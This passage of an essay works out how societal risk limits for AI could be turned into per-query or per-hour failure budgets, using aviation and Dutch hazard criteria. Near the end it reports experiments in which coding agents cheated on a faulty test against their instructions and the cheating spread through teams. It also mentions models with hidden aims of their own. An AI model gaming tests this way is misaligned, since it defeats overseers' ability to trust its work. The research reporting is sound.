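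The company would then trace the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. For a biological weapon, the steps might be coming up with an attack, making the weapon and releasing it. Next, the company would estimate how capable a model could become before the risk crossed the limit, and require safeguards once a model reached that level. Capability is far easier to test than risk, so the company would base everyday decisions mostly on capability and use the risk threshold to justify the capability level it chose.

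The main argument for a risk threshold is that it addresses harm directly. A very capable model may do little damage, and one capability limit may correspond to a much larger risk than a company's other limits do. Stating every limit in deaths or dollars would let a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety money where it prevents the most harm. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would achieve this. A threshold adds a commitment to act on the estimates, and it stops a company from deciding, after seeing a result, that the result is acceptable. It also leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards, though regulators would need considerable expertise to check the estimates.

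The strongest argument against setting a total acceptable risk is that nobody can estimate these risks well. AI has caused few large disasters from which to learn, and researchers do not fully understand why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) add that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and they recommend limits with a margin of safety. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors only for bands, such as powers of ten, and combine these into an overall estimate. Bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but a model's band could include the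 threshold, leaving it unclear whether the model exceeds it.

A threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates, so the temptation to call a result acceptable may just move to an earlier stage. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step towards a harm to a different assessor, so that each has less influence over the final estimate. Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its maker to answer for all of them. They accept this and propose that regulators specify which harms count. Some also object that society cannot agree on an acceptable risk, and they reply that companies already choose one implicitly whenever they release a model.

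They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them, which seems right while estimates can be wrong by several powers of ten. They think the largest risks come from a few big decisions, such as whether to train or release a model, so a threshold would apply to each of those decisions. To get a failure budget, someone would still have to turn that threshold into a limit per query.

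Levy and Perl regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the threshold, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers or owners. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, developers have to show that they meet it, and outside inspectors check. AI relies mostly on companies governing themselves, so having a public authority set the threshold, as Levy and Perl propose, would bring it closer to those industries.

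AI companies have said little about how much total risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's safety policy 7% on setting a risk tolerance and recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI lab that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

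### What the total covers

Even if the parties agree on a number, they could disagree about what it applies to, and the resulting limits could differ by orders of magnitude. Much of AI's harm adds to dangers that already exist, such as fraud and cyberattacks. If a country already faces a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a major cyberattack, even a harmless AI system would fail a one-in-a-million limit on the total risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer to limit the added risk, or marginal risk, in most such cases. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

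The baseline for measuring added risk is open to dispute. It could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models, but the second choice would let each company use others' recklessness to excuse its own. Suppose ten developers in turn each add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a biological attack, and each counts the previous models as part of the baseline. Each developer stays within a limit of 0.01 percentage points, but together they add 0.1.

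A limit for one model differs from a limit for all AI in the same way. The Dutch criterion for moving hazardous materials applies to each kilometre of a route. Jongejan fitted a line of the same slope to the estimated risk of all such transport by road in the country and got 1.5 ÷ n² a year, 150 times the limit for a single kilometre. Combining kinds of harm changes the number too. American regulators limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch to 30 in a million each, then replaced the three limits with a single one of 100 in a million.

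Geographic scope can matter more than any of these, because AI companies sell worldwide while most safety limits are national. Scaling Vrijling's formula by population, from about 16 million people to 8 billion, raises its total from 100 deaths to 50,000. The table shows the budget per query for several possible totals, assuming a trillion queries a year and counting only failures that kill one person (c = 1).

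| Basis for the total | Deaths a year | Budget per query |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation's yearly deaths | 150 | 1.5 × 10^-10 |
| Vrijling's formula, imposed risk (β = 0.01), worldwide | 500 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| Aviation's risk per flight, applied to each query | 33,000 | 3.3 × 10^-8 |
| Vrijling's formula, β = 1, worldwide | 50,000 | 5 × 10^-8 |

All four have some claim to be reasonable, and the largest is more than 300 times the smallest.

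F-N curves also count only deaths, so they cannot record severe harm to human rights, inequality or unwelcome changes to a society's values, all of which Raman and colleagues include among the risks that can be intolerable. Laws that cover more than deaths have to set how much of one harm equals another. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the most advanced models, set the level of a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which works out to $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. The definition that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, a million deaths or $100 billion, works out to $100,000 per death, which is 200 times less.

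The two laws set a severity but no frequency, so on an F-N graph they would fix a position on the horizontal axis but no height. California's law refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. By contrast, the Dutch criterion allows a single site to cause 50 or more deaths at most once in 2.5 million years. If one developer expected a catastrophe, as the laws define it, once in a century and another expected one once in ten million years, neither law would determine which risk was acceptable. California also counts only harm from a single incident, so a chatbot that killed 900 people a year, one at a time, would never reach its threshold.

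Society must also decide whether lives saved may offset lives lost. Suppose a medical chatbot gives advice that kills 1,000 people a year and saves 10,000. Counting net deaths would put no limit on it, while counting every death it causes would put it far above aviation's 150 deaths. Cost-benefit reasoning favours the net count, but the people the chatbot kills are not the people it saves, and they may have had a safer alternative. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the limit. They interpret the common advice to ignore benefits when risk exceeds the limit as applying only later, when someone checks an activity against it. A useful product could then have a higher limit, but its maker could not excuse a breach by pointing to the people it had helped.

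### Whether extinction has a tolerable rate

Some people reject any risk of harm on the scale of human extinction. The essay *How reasonable is taking extinction risk* compares taking such risks repeatedly to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The prize does not matter because the player will almost certainly die. The essay argues that a society that keeps allowing such risks likewise practically guarantees its own extinction.

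When the yearly risk is high, the mathematics supports the argument that repeated risk makes extinction inevitable. A 1% yearly risk adds up to a 63% chance of extinction within a century. At one in 100 million a year, the chance over a century is one in a million, and it would take 69 million years to reach 50%. The risk may also fall. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total over all future time is about 2%. So repeated risk does not by itself make extinction inevitable, and the argument does not rule out accepting a yearly risk that is low enough or falls fast enough.

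PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports on Stuart Russell's testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said that humanity would accept a risk from AI of close to one in 100 million per year, and that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. This is his judgement, not a survey result. Like the British officials, he matched the limit to an existing record, but his was for a natural hazard that nobody chose. Compton's limit of three in a million, which he set for a single event, equals 300 years of risk at Russell's rate. Both limits are more lenient than the F-N criteria would be if extended to 8 billion deaths, where even the gentler slope gives about 10^-13 a year.

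Demanding zero risk causes its own problems. Jongejan notes that a government accepting no probability of harm would have to move millions of Dutch people to higher ground, where they might face other dangers. The essay on extinction allows exceptions when the gamble reduces other extinction risks or when people face a fate worse than death.

Forecasts suggest that the exception for other extinction risks would be hard to use at present. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI advances rapidly, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is well short of extinction. If other causes account for roughly five percentage points, even an AI that removed all of them would add more risk than it removed. Subtracting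 medians gives only a rough estimate, but the gap is wide.

Delaying a technology can be a strict response to its risk without requiring that the risk be zero. Suppose a technology would bring a benefit worth 100 and has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible loss worth 2,000. Going ahead now gains 100 − 20 = 80 on average. If a study could first establish whether the technology is safe, and the delay cut the benefit to 90, waiting would gain 0.99 × 90, or about 89, so even someone with no special fear of disaster would wait. Jongejan explains that this holds only when the harm is irreversible and waiting brings new knowledge. Extinction is clearly irreversible, so the dispute is mostly over how much people would learn during a pause. The engineer writing for MIRI very roughly expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk by a factor of ten to 100 and heavy investment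 in safety research to cut it by another factor of ten, but does not think this would bring the risk down to Compton's limit.

If a regulator adopted Russell's rate, dividing it by a trillion queries would give a budget of 10^-20 per query, far below what testers could measure. The division would also wrongly assume that risk is proportional to the number of queries. If a model had a hidden aim that could lead to extinction, every copy would share it, so halving the number of queries would not halve the risk.

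## Dividing the total among uses

Engineers need a limit for one system and one kind of failure, so the total a regulator chooses has to be divided among developers, then among kinds of failure, and finally among queries or hours of use. The following example does this for an imaginary model. Its inputs are round numbers assumed for easy arithmetic, not estimates of how dangerous AI is or proposals for how much risk people should accept.

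### A worked example

Suppose society tolerates one event per century in which general-purpose AI kills more than 50 people. The threshold of 50 people comes from the California and New York laws, but the frequency is invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose AI | One event a century | 10^-2 events a year |
| One model | A 10% share | 10^-3 events a year |
| One failure condition | One of ten, with equal shares | 10^-4 events a year |
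| One query | 10^12 queries a year | 10^-16 events per query |
| One failure | One in a million leads to the event | Failure budget of 10^-10 per query |

The ten failure conditions might include helping someone make a biological weapon, or disrupting a power grid while working as an agent. The number ten is as arbitrary as the 100 conditions that British officials assumed for aircraft.

The last step applies the harm conversion factor, c. Someone who gets a usable weapon recipe from a chatbot must still want to use it, obtain the materials, make the weapon and release it, and most people would fail or give up along the way. If one failure in a million ends in mass death, the model can fail a million times as often as the event may happen. In one line, the calculation is

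(10^-2 × 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (10^12 × 10^-6) = 10^-10.

At that rate the model would fail 100 times a year, and each failure would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the event, so the total risk would again be 10^-4 a year.

Raman and colleagues describe how, for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration combines the likelihood that a device malfunctions, the likelihood that the malfunction harms a patient and the number of patients exposed. These correspond to p, c and N.

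If the model instead works as an agent for 10^9 hours a year (about 114,000 agents running day and night), the same 10^-4 events a year becomes 10^-13 events per agent-hour. With the same c, the failure budget is 10^-7 per hour, which again allows 100 failures a year. A model that served both chatbot users and agents would have to split the allowance between the two uses.

Using the same c for chatbots and agents probably treats agents too leniently. A chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it, while an agent with access to a payment system or a power network can cause damage directly. If one agent failure in 10,000 led to the event, the budget would fall to 10^-9 per hour, or one failure a year.

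That is the same figure as the airliner limit, but the two aren't directly comparable because the airliner limit applies to conditions that are catastrophic in themselves. The comparable figure for the agents is 10^-13 events per agent-hour, which is 10,000 times stricter than the airliner limit. The gap has two causes. The FAA assumed that the 737 MAX fleet would fly 14.4 million hours a year, so a condition at the airliner limit would occur 0.0144 times a year, 144 times as often as the example allows. The agents also work about 70 times as many hours as the aircraft fly.

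### Which input moves the result most

The calculation only multiplies and divides its inputs, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the budget tenfold. Some inputs could be further off than others. The table changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. Its ranges are also assumptions, though the range for the total is as wide as the gap between the Swiss and British limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people.

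| Input | Value in the example | Range | Budget per query | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events tolerated from all AI | 10^-2 a year | 10^-6 to 10^-1 | 10^-14 to 10^-9 | 100,000 |
| The model's share | 10% | 1% to 50% | 10^-11 to 5 × 10^-10 | 50 |
| Number of failure conditions | 10 | 3 to 100 | 10^-11 to 3 × 10^-10 | 33 |
| Queries a year | 10^12 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^-11 to 10^-10 | 10 |
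| Harm conversion factor | 10^-6 | 10^-9 to 10^-3 | 10^-13 to 10^-7 | 1,000,000 |

On these ranges, the harm conversion factor, c, affects the result most. Depending on its value, the model could be allowed to fail anywhere from once a decade to 100,000 times a year. The total has the second-largest effect, but a government can set it, whereas c depends on what criminals, companies and emergency services do after the model fails. The FAA's guess at the equivalent figure for the 737 MAX was probably too low, even though engineers can time crews in a simulator. The guess will be worse for an event that has never happened.

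The factor c can also change while the model stays the same. Cheaper laboratory equipment would make a leaked recipe more dangerous, and better screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA would make it less dangerous. A government that can't get the failure rate down to 10^-10 per query could therefore spend money on lowering c instead. If screening cut c by a factor of ten, the budget would rise to 10^-9.

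### Units of exposure

The choice between queries and agent-hours did not change the number of failures allowed, because the same allowance was divided by a forecast of each. The choice does affect which systems pass and what happens when people start using the model differently.

| Unit | What it counts well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Wrong or dangerous answers that do their harm at once; companies already log it | Harm that builds up over many messages; the difference between a small request and a large one |
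| Conversation | Advice or persuasion that goes wrong gradually | Length; a user can spread one project over many conversations |
| User-year | Risk to each user, in a form comparable with other yearly risks | How heavily each person uses the system; harm to people who never use it |
| Agent-hour | Continuous work, in a form comparable with flight hours | How fast the agent works and what it has access to |
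| Task | What the customer wanted done | The size of the task and the number of attempts |

Hours are a worse measure for agents than for aircraft, because an airliner's speed hardly changes from one generation to the next, while an agent's speed may double within a year. If a new model does the same tasks in half the time and fails just as many, its failure rate per hour doubles although nobody is in more danger. A company could also meet an hourly limit by letting its agents idle.

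How long an agent runs may have little to do with how much harm it causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a released test run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but only two of them, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. An agent that made the same two mistakes in two minutes would have 11 times as many mistakes per hour. For agents that can act on other systems, the number of such outside changes may be a better unit than any of the five in the table, although a regulator would still have to distinguish between sending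 a message and deleting a database.

Measuring failures per step is no better than measuring them per hour, because an agent that keeps making mistakes takes more steps, which makes its failure rate per step look better. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

The size of the unit to which a limit applies can change which option is acceptable. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes for hazardous materials under the Dutch limit, which applies to each kilometre. On one route, every kilometre just meets the limit. On the other, one kilometre has five times the permitted risk and the remaining 24 have very little. The first route passes and the second fails, although the second has only about a fifth of the total risk. A per-query limit on each feature of an AI product could go wrong in the same way, by ruling out a product with one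 risky, rarely used feature while allowing one whose features all just meet the limit.

Some risks don't depend on how much a system is used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10^-6 as broadly acceptable. A running reactor is a hazard however much electricity people draw from it. Similarly, a model might be stolen or pursue an aim of its own however many queries it answers, so a limit per model-year would suit these risks better than a limit per query.

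### Small failures over a long run

Because an agent's run has many steps, a limit per hour or per task implies a much lower limit per step. If each step goes wrong with probability q, independently of the others, a run of m steps has no errors with probability (1 − q)^m. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has just under a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and a 37% chance of completing 100. In the worked example, an agent that takes 100 steps an hour would need a failure rate of at most 10^-9 per step to meet the budget of 10^-7 per hour.

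The formula treats every error as final, but agents correct some of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Step errors therefore need their own conversion factor too, and multiplying step error rates without it would overstate how often tasks fail.

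Wang and colleagues had an AI model, Claude, read 95 failed runs and trace the first fault in each. The typical fault entered 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the fault. Because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often agents catch mistakes in general.

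A failure budget per hour makes sense only if risk builds up evenly during a run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, which were about four times as long. With a constant and independent failure rate, success would have fallen to about 34% (0.763 to the fourth power), so on average the models did better than the simple formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, did worse, scoring 22% on long tasks when its short-task score implied 33%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such shortfalls to errors that lead to further errors. That explanation looks doubtful, since errors that merely come in clusters leave more runs free of errors. It seems more likely that the longer tasks had harder steps, or that the model became less reliable as it went on.

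Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simpler pattern. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI agents by how long their tasks would take a person. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, its success rate would have a half-life. An agent that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord abandoned this view in 2026 and concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

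Zhao argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If each task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are much harder than others, the hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the tasks that agents survive for longer are mostly easy ones. The combined failure rate then appears to fall, although the rate within each task is constant.

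Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. Zhao finds that repeated attempts in METR's data all succeed more often than this. In another analysis that Zhao cites, the task length at which four attempts in a row all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the length for one attempt. With a constant failure rate, it would be four times shorter.

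One reading is that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. On Zhao's model, the figure of 2.3 would mean that a task ten times as long carries about 44 times the risk of failure, at least while that risk is small. Or human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI, which Zhao says can't be ruled out from the data. The data also cover ordinary failures to finish a task, and rare disasters may behave differently. Still, a regulator who tested agents on one-hour runs and applied the hourly rate to ten-hour runs could underestimate the risk several times over.

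### Equal and weighted shares

The worked example gave each failure condition the same share. An equal division is easy to explain and needs no information about the conditions, but it is wasteful if some risks are much cheaper to reduce than others. Suppose two conditions share a total allowance of 1 unit of risk, and holding a condition to a risk of x costs a ÷ x, where a is 1 for the first condition and 100 for the second. Equal shares would cost 202 units. The cheapest division gives the second condition ten times the allowance of the first and costs 121, which is 40% less for the same total risk.

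Ideally, Jongejan would divide a national total according to the cost of reducing risk a little further in each place. In his view, demanding the same limit on societal risk everywhere confuses efficiency with fairness to individuals, which limits on individual risk already protect. The weakness of his approach is that it gives developers less reason to build carefully, since a carelessly built system may be more expensive to make safe and would then get a larger allowance.

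Because these costs are hard to estimate, Jongejan proposes dividing the allowance by size instead. He measures a route's size by dividing the tonnage of each substance it carries by that substance's threshold in European law and adding the results. The threshold is 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas and 25 for chlorine, so a tonne of chlorine counts as much as eight of gas. In his hypothetical network of six roads, the busiest carries 250,000 tonnes of gas and 5,000 of chlorine. Its size is 1,450 out of a total of 4,075, so it gets 36% of the national allowance. He doesn't claim that the method is scientifically sound and offers it mainly to start a debate.

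Weighting by hazard would suit AI queries as well. A request for a poem can hardly produce a weapon recipe, so there is little point in spreading the allowance for biological weapons over all trillion queries. If one query in a thousand touched on dangerous biology, the allowance of 100 failures a year would give each of those queries a budget of 10^-7, instead of 10^-10 for every query. The total allowed risk would stay the same, and developers would know which queries to focus on. The division would fail if users could get the same recipe from a request that looked harmless.

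A similar choice arises when dividing the total among developers. With equal shares, a start-up handling a billion queries a year could fail 1,000 times as often per query as a company handling a trillion. Shares based on use would hold both to the same rate but give the larger company most of the allowance. Neither method covers models that people download and run on their own computers, because nobody counts those queries.

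### The Dutch formula

Dutch engineers worked out how to get from a national total to a limit for one site. They begin with the criterion E + kσ < 100 × β, from Houben, Vrijling and van Hengel (1995), in *A framework for risk evaluation*. For M independent sites, TU Delft gives the limit on the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill n or more people at any one of them as

F ≤ C ÷ n², where C = (100β ÷ (k√M))².

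The formula follows from the national criterion. Suppose each of M sites has a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The expected deaths are E = Mpn, and the standard deviation is about σ = n√(Mp). When accidents are rare, the standard deviation is much larger than the expected deaths, so the criterion is roughly kn√(Mp) < 100β. Solving for p gives the formula, in which n² comes from the σ term. Doubling the number of sites halves the limit on p for each.

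With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C comes to 10^-3, the actual Dutch limit for hazardous sites. Although this limit is formally derived from a societal total, someone appears to have chosen β to reproduce a limit that already existed. The standard values of β differ by factors of ten, and 0.03 is not one of them. The Dutch had also first set the limit for gas filling stations.

Not everyone accepts the σ term. *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) argues that local limits should be consistent with wider interests, and questions the claim that limits should reflect strong aversion to large accidents. Without σ, accidents that kill 1,000 people could happen at a site about 3,000 times as often as the Dutch limit allows.

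The Dutch formula also gives a rough check on the worked example. For ten models, β = 0.01 (for a risk that others impose), and events that kill 50 people in the Netherlands, the limit is about 4 × 10^-6 events a year per model. The example's limit was 10^-3 a year per model worldwide. If events struck countries in proportion to their population, the Dutch share would be about one in 500, or 2 × 10^-6 a year per model. The example's invented total of one event a century is therefore within a factor of about two of the total from the Dutch method.

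### Allowances in recent AI research

Several recent papers on AI divide up an allowance for failure, but none starts from a total that society accepts. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, come closest to the formal structure of an apportionment. Their system monitors a deployed AI and estimates how much risk comes from its data, its hardware and the model itself. Each of these has its own risk limit. The operator picks δ, the highest acceptable probability that any of the three exceeds its limit at any time during the next T steps (here T is a number of steps, not a tolerated total). The simplest rule gives each component at each step an equal share:

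δ ÷ (3T).

For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, the share is about 3.3 in a million. The rule works even when the failures depend on one another, because the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Banerjee and Raju call it easy to implement but not necessarily efficient.

The rule requires the monitor's estimate of each probability to be wrong by no more than the share itself, which is about three in a million in this case. Over a trillion steps, the allowed error falls to about 3 × 10^-15. The operator supplies both the risk limits and δ, and the proof works for any δ between 0 and 1.

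*Evaluation Blindness* allows one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as credit or medical triage, five for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. It bases the strictest figure on financial regulation and what it considers normal for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, so that figure comes from current practice in regulated industries. It describes a credit assistant that handles 100,000 requests a month and has one critical and one high-severity failure, which together count as five points against an allowance of 100. (The published table puts the assistant at 50% of its budget, but the paper's formula gives 5%.) The same allowance would let the assistant make 33 critical errors every month. Over a trillion requests a year, it would permit about 333 million critical errors, compared with the 100 failures in the worked example.

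In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad describe their per-request caps on severe harms only in words, such as "extremely low" for severe clinical errors. They call the caps value judgements that the operator should not make alone, since looser caps would make more of its products look acceptable. They suggest involving sector regulators, independent reviewers or the communities at risk, and want the reasons for the caps published.

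They also want each cap to hold for every affected group, not just on average. Suppose 1% of users write in a language the model handles badly, and it fails them 50 times as often as everyone else. The average failure rate is then only about 1.5 times the rate for other users, so the model could meet its average limit while failing those users at 34 times that limit.

Levy and Perl explain that a societal total is missing because AI is moving into work, such as emergency response and acute triage, where people used to rely on instinct. This work has no agreed failure rate to copy and no accident record from which to derive one. Levy and Perl want regulators to hold structured public deliberations on a figure, and standards bodies such as IEEE and ISO to turn it into technical requirements.

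### Failures that depend on one another

Dividing a total number of expected failures by the number of uses works even when failures are linked, because expected counts add up whether or not failures are independent. The per-use budget applies to the failure rate in real use, when many copies of a model work side by side. Testing one copy at a time may give a different rate.

Experiments with teams of AI agents show how large the difference can be. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Each agent had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task it could not complete. An agent could follow the instructions and fail, or cheat by returning the answer the faulty test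 expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. When that record included a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The model was the same in each case. A company that set its failure budget from the solo test would expect 7 in 100 agents to cheat, but as many as 94 could do so.

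In one experiment, cheating spread among agents even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 went on to cheat, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test.

Vaid also tested whether cheating could spread through a large organisation. He built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the recent work of six neighbours, and placed one cheat in each network along with 64 agents that always submitted honest code. None of the work was labelled as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share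 after three rounds was 12%.

The effect was far from universal. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, planted the first cheat and set programming problems with one faulty test, so they can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in real companies. Cheating on a test is also different from harming someone. The results are still good evidence that a failure rate can depend on what other agents are doing, which a calculation with one fixed p leaves out.

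Agents can also fail together without influencing one another, because they share a component. In the records of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, Wang and colleagues found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A similar fault in a widely used service could affect thousands of customers in the same hour.

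The Dutch formula assumes that sites fail independently. If all M sites fail at the same moment, one accident kills Mn people, and the standard deviation rises from n√(Mp) to Mn√p. The limit for each site is then M times stricter, so for 1,000 sites, C falls from 10^-3 to 10^-6. Copies of one AI model are closer to this case than chemical plants are, because they have the same weights and so the same weaknesses. Under aviation's rule for faults that may not be independent, a thousand copies of one model would count as one component.

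Clustering also matters when the failure rate stays the same, because harm can grow faster than the number of failures. A bank can refund 100 customers over a year, but 100,000 wrong payments in an afternoon might cause a run on it. Suppose one failure in ten happens in a cluster, and a clustered failure is 100 times as likely to lead to disaster as an isolated one because it overwhelms the people who would normally contain it. The average harm conversion factor then rises about 11-fold, and the failure budget in the worked example drops from 10^-10 to about 9 × 10^-12 per query.

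A regulator could deal with this by setting a separate limit on batches of failures, like an F-N curve. Alongside the budget per query, it might require that a single cause make more than 1,000 copies of a model fail within a day no more than once in a set number of years. Developers could meet such a limit without lowering the ordinary failure rate, for example by updating customers in stages or keeping agents from reading one another's unchecked work. Vaid's results give some support to the second measure. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record.

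## Deciding what counts as a failure

The worked example divided its allowance among ten failure conditions but named only two of them, helping someone make a biological weapon and disrupting a power grid. A real budget would need all ten written out, because testers have to know which answers to count before they can measure a failure probability, and each kind of failure has its own harm conversion factor. The list also has to cover every way the model could cause the harm in question. If the model had an eleventh failure condition as risky as the others, it could pass all ten tests and still exceed its total allowance by 10%.

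Aircraft engineers make a closed list of failures in a functional hazard assessment by going through a system's functions one by one. The list is closed because a system has a limited number of functions and each can go wrong in only a few ways.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the method to an aircraft system that contains a neural network. The system uses a camera to detect no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots if they are approaching one. The warning can fail in three ways. The system can be down without the crew knowing, it can sound an alert when there is no sign, or it can miss a sign. An earlier assessment treated a missed sign as if the whole system were down, although a fully working system can also miss one. Such a mistake is easy to correct when the list of failures is this short.

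### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Pai starts from the 10^-3 per flight hour that aviation allows for minor failure conditions. A failure of the warning counts as minor because pilots look for the signs themselves and the system only backs them up. Pai then divides the allowance with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, and assigns 4 × 10^-4 per flight to missed signs. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

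To turn this into a requirement for the network, Pai needs to know how many images the network receives. The system has to recognise signs from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about 20 while it brakes, which leaves roughly 1.2 seconds for detection. The system uses 12 images and sounds the alert if the network finds the sign in at least six.

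A missed sign therefore takes seven or more missed images. If the network misses each image with probability m, independently of the others, then

P(missed sign) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i),

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10^-4 when m is about 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, at which the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. Testers can check a rate that high. By Pai's calculation, some 26,400 independent images would keep the gap between the measured and true miss rates below 1.2 percentage points, with at most one chance in 1,000 of a larger gap.

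Aviation doesn't normally assign failure probabilities to software. Pai argues that a probability makes sense here because, although the network always gives the same answer to the same image, some images turn up more often than others, so its wrong answers have a frequency. That frequency applies only to the mix of images the engineers expected.

The assumption that misses are independent is false, since 12 images taken in about a second show the same sign in the same fog. If the network either caught a sign in every image or missed it in every image, a miss rate of 0.1 would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are linked and uses the formula only to set requirements. Engineers would still have to check on realistic sequences that the finished system misses no more than one sign in 5,000. Pai also leaves out false alarms, which makes the requirements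 more lenient than they should be.

Even so, the derivation turns a safety objective into a number that a machine-learning engineer can use. This is possible because nobody disputes what a failure is, since it depends only on whether there was a no-entry sign and whether the alert sounded. The earlier analysis of the system used a different probability formula and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image, less than twice Pai's figure.

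### Why a chatbot has no closed list

A chatbot's functions are whatever its users ask for, and their requests change over time. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. It could include fixing a boiler, treating a rash and ending a marriage, each with its own hazards. An assessor could list the most common requests, but the list would never be complete, and rare requests may be the dangerous ones.

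Even for a known function, the text of an answer may not show whether it was a failure. A parent might reasonably ask how much of a painkiller is dangerous, but the same question from someone who has talked about suicide is a warning sign. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that the warning signs may be in a separate, earlier conversation. A model now writes short notes about such signs, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. A tester who sees only one question and its answer therefore can't always tell whether the answer was a failure, and a per-query budget may count one failure spread over several conversations as separate events.

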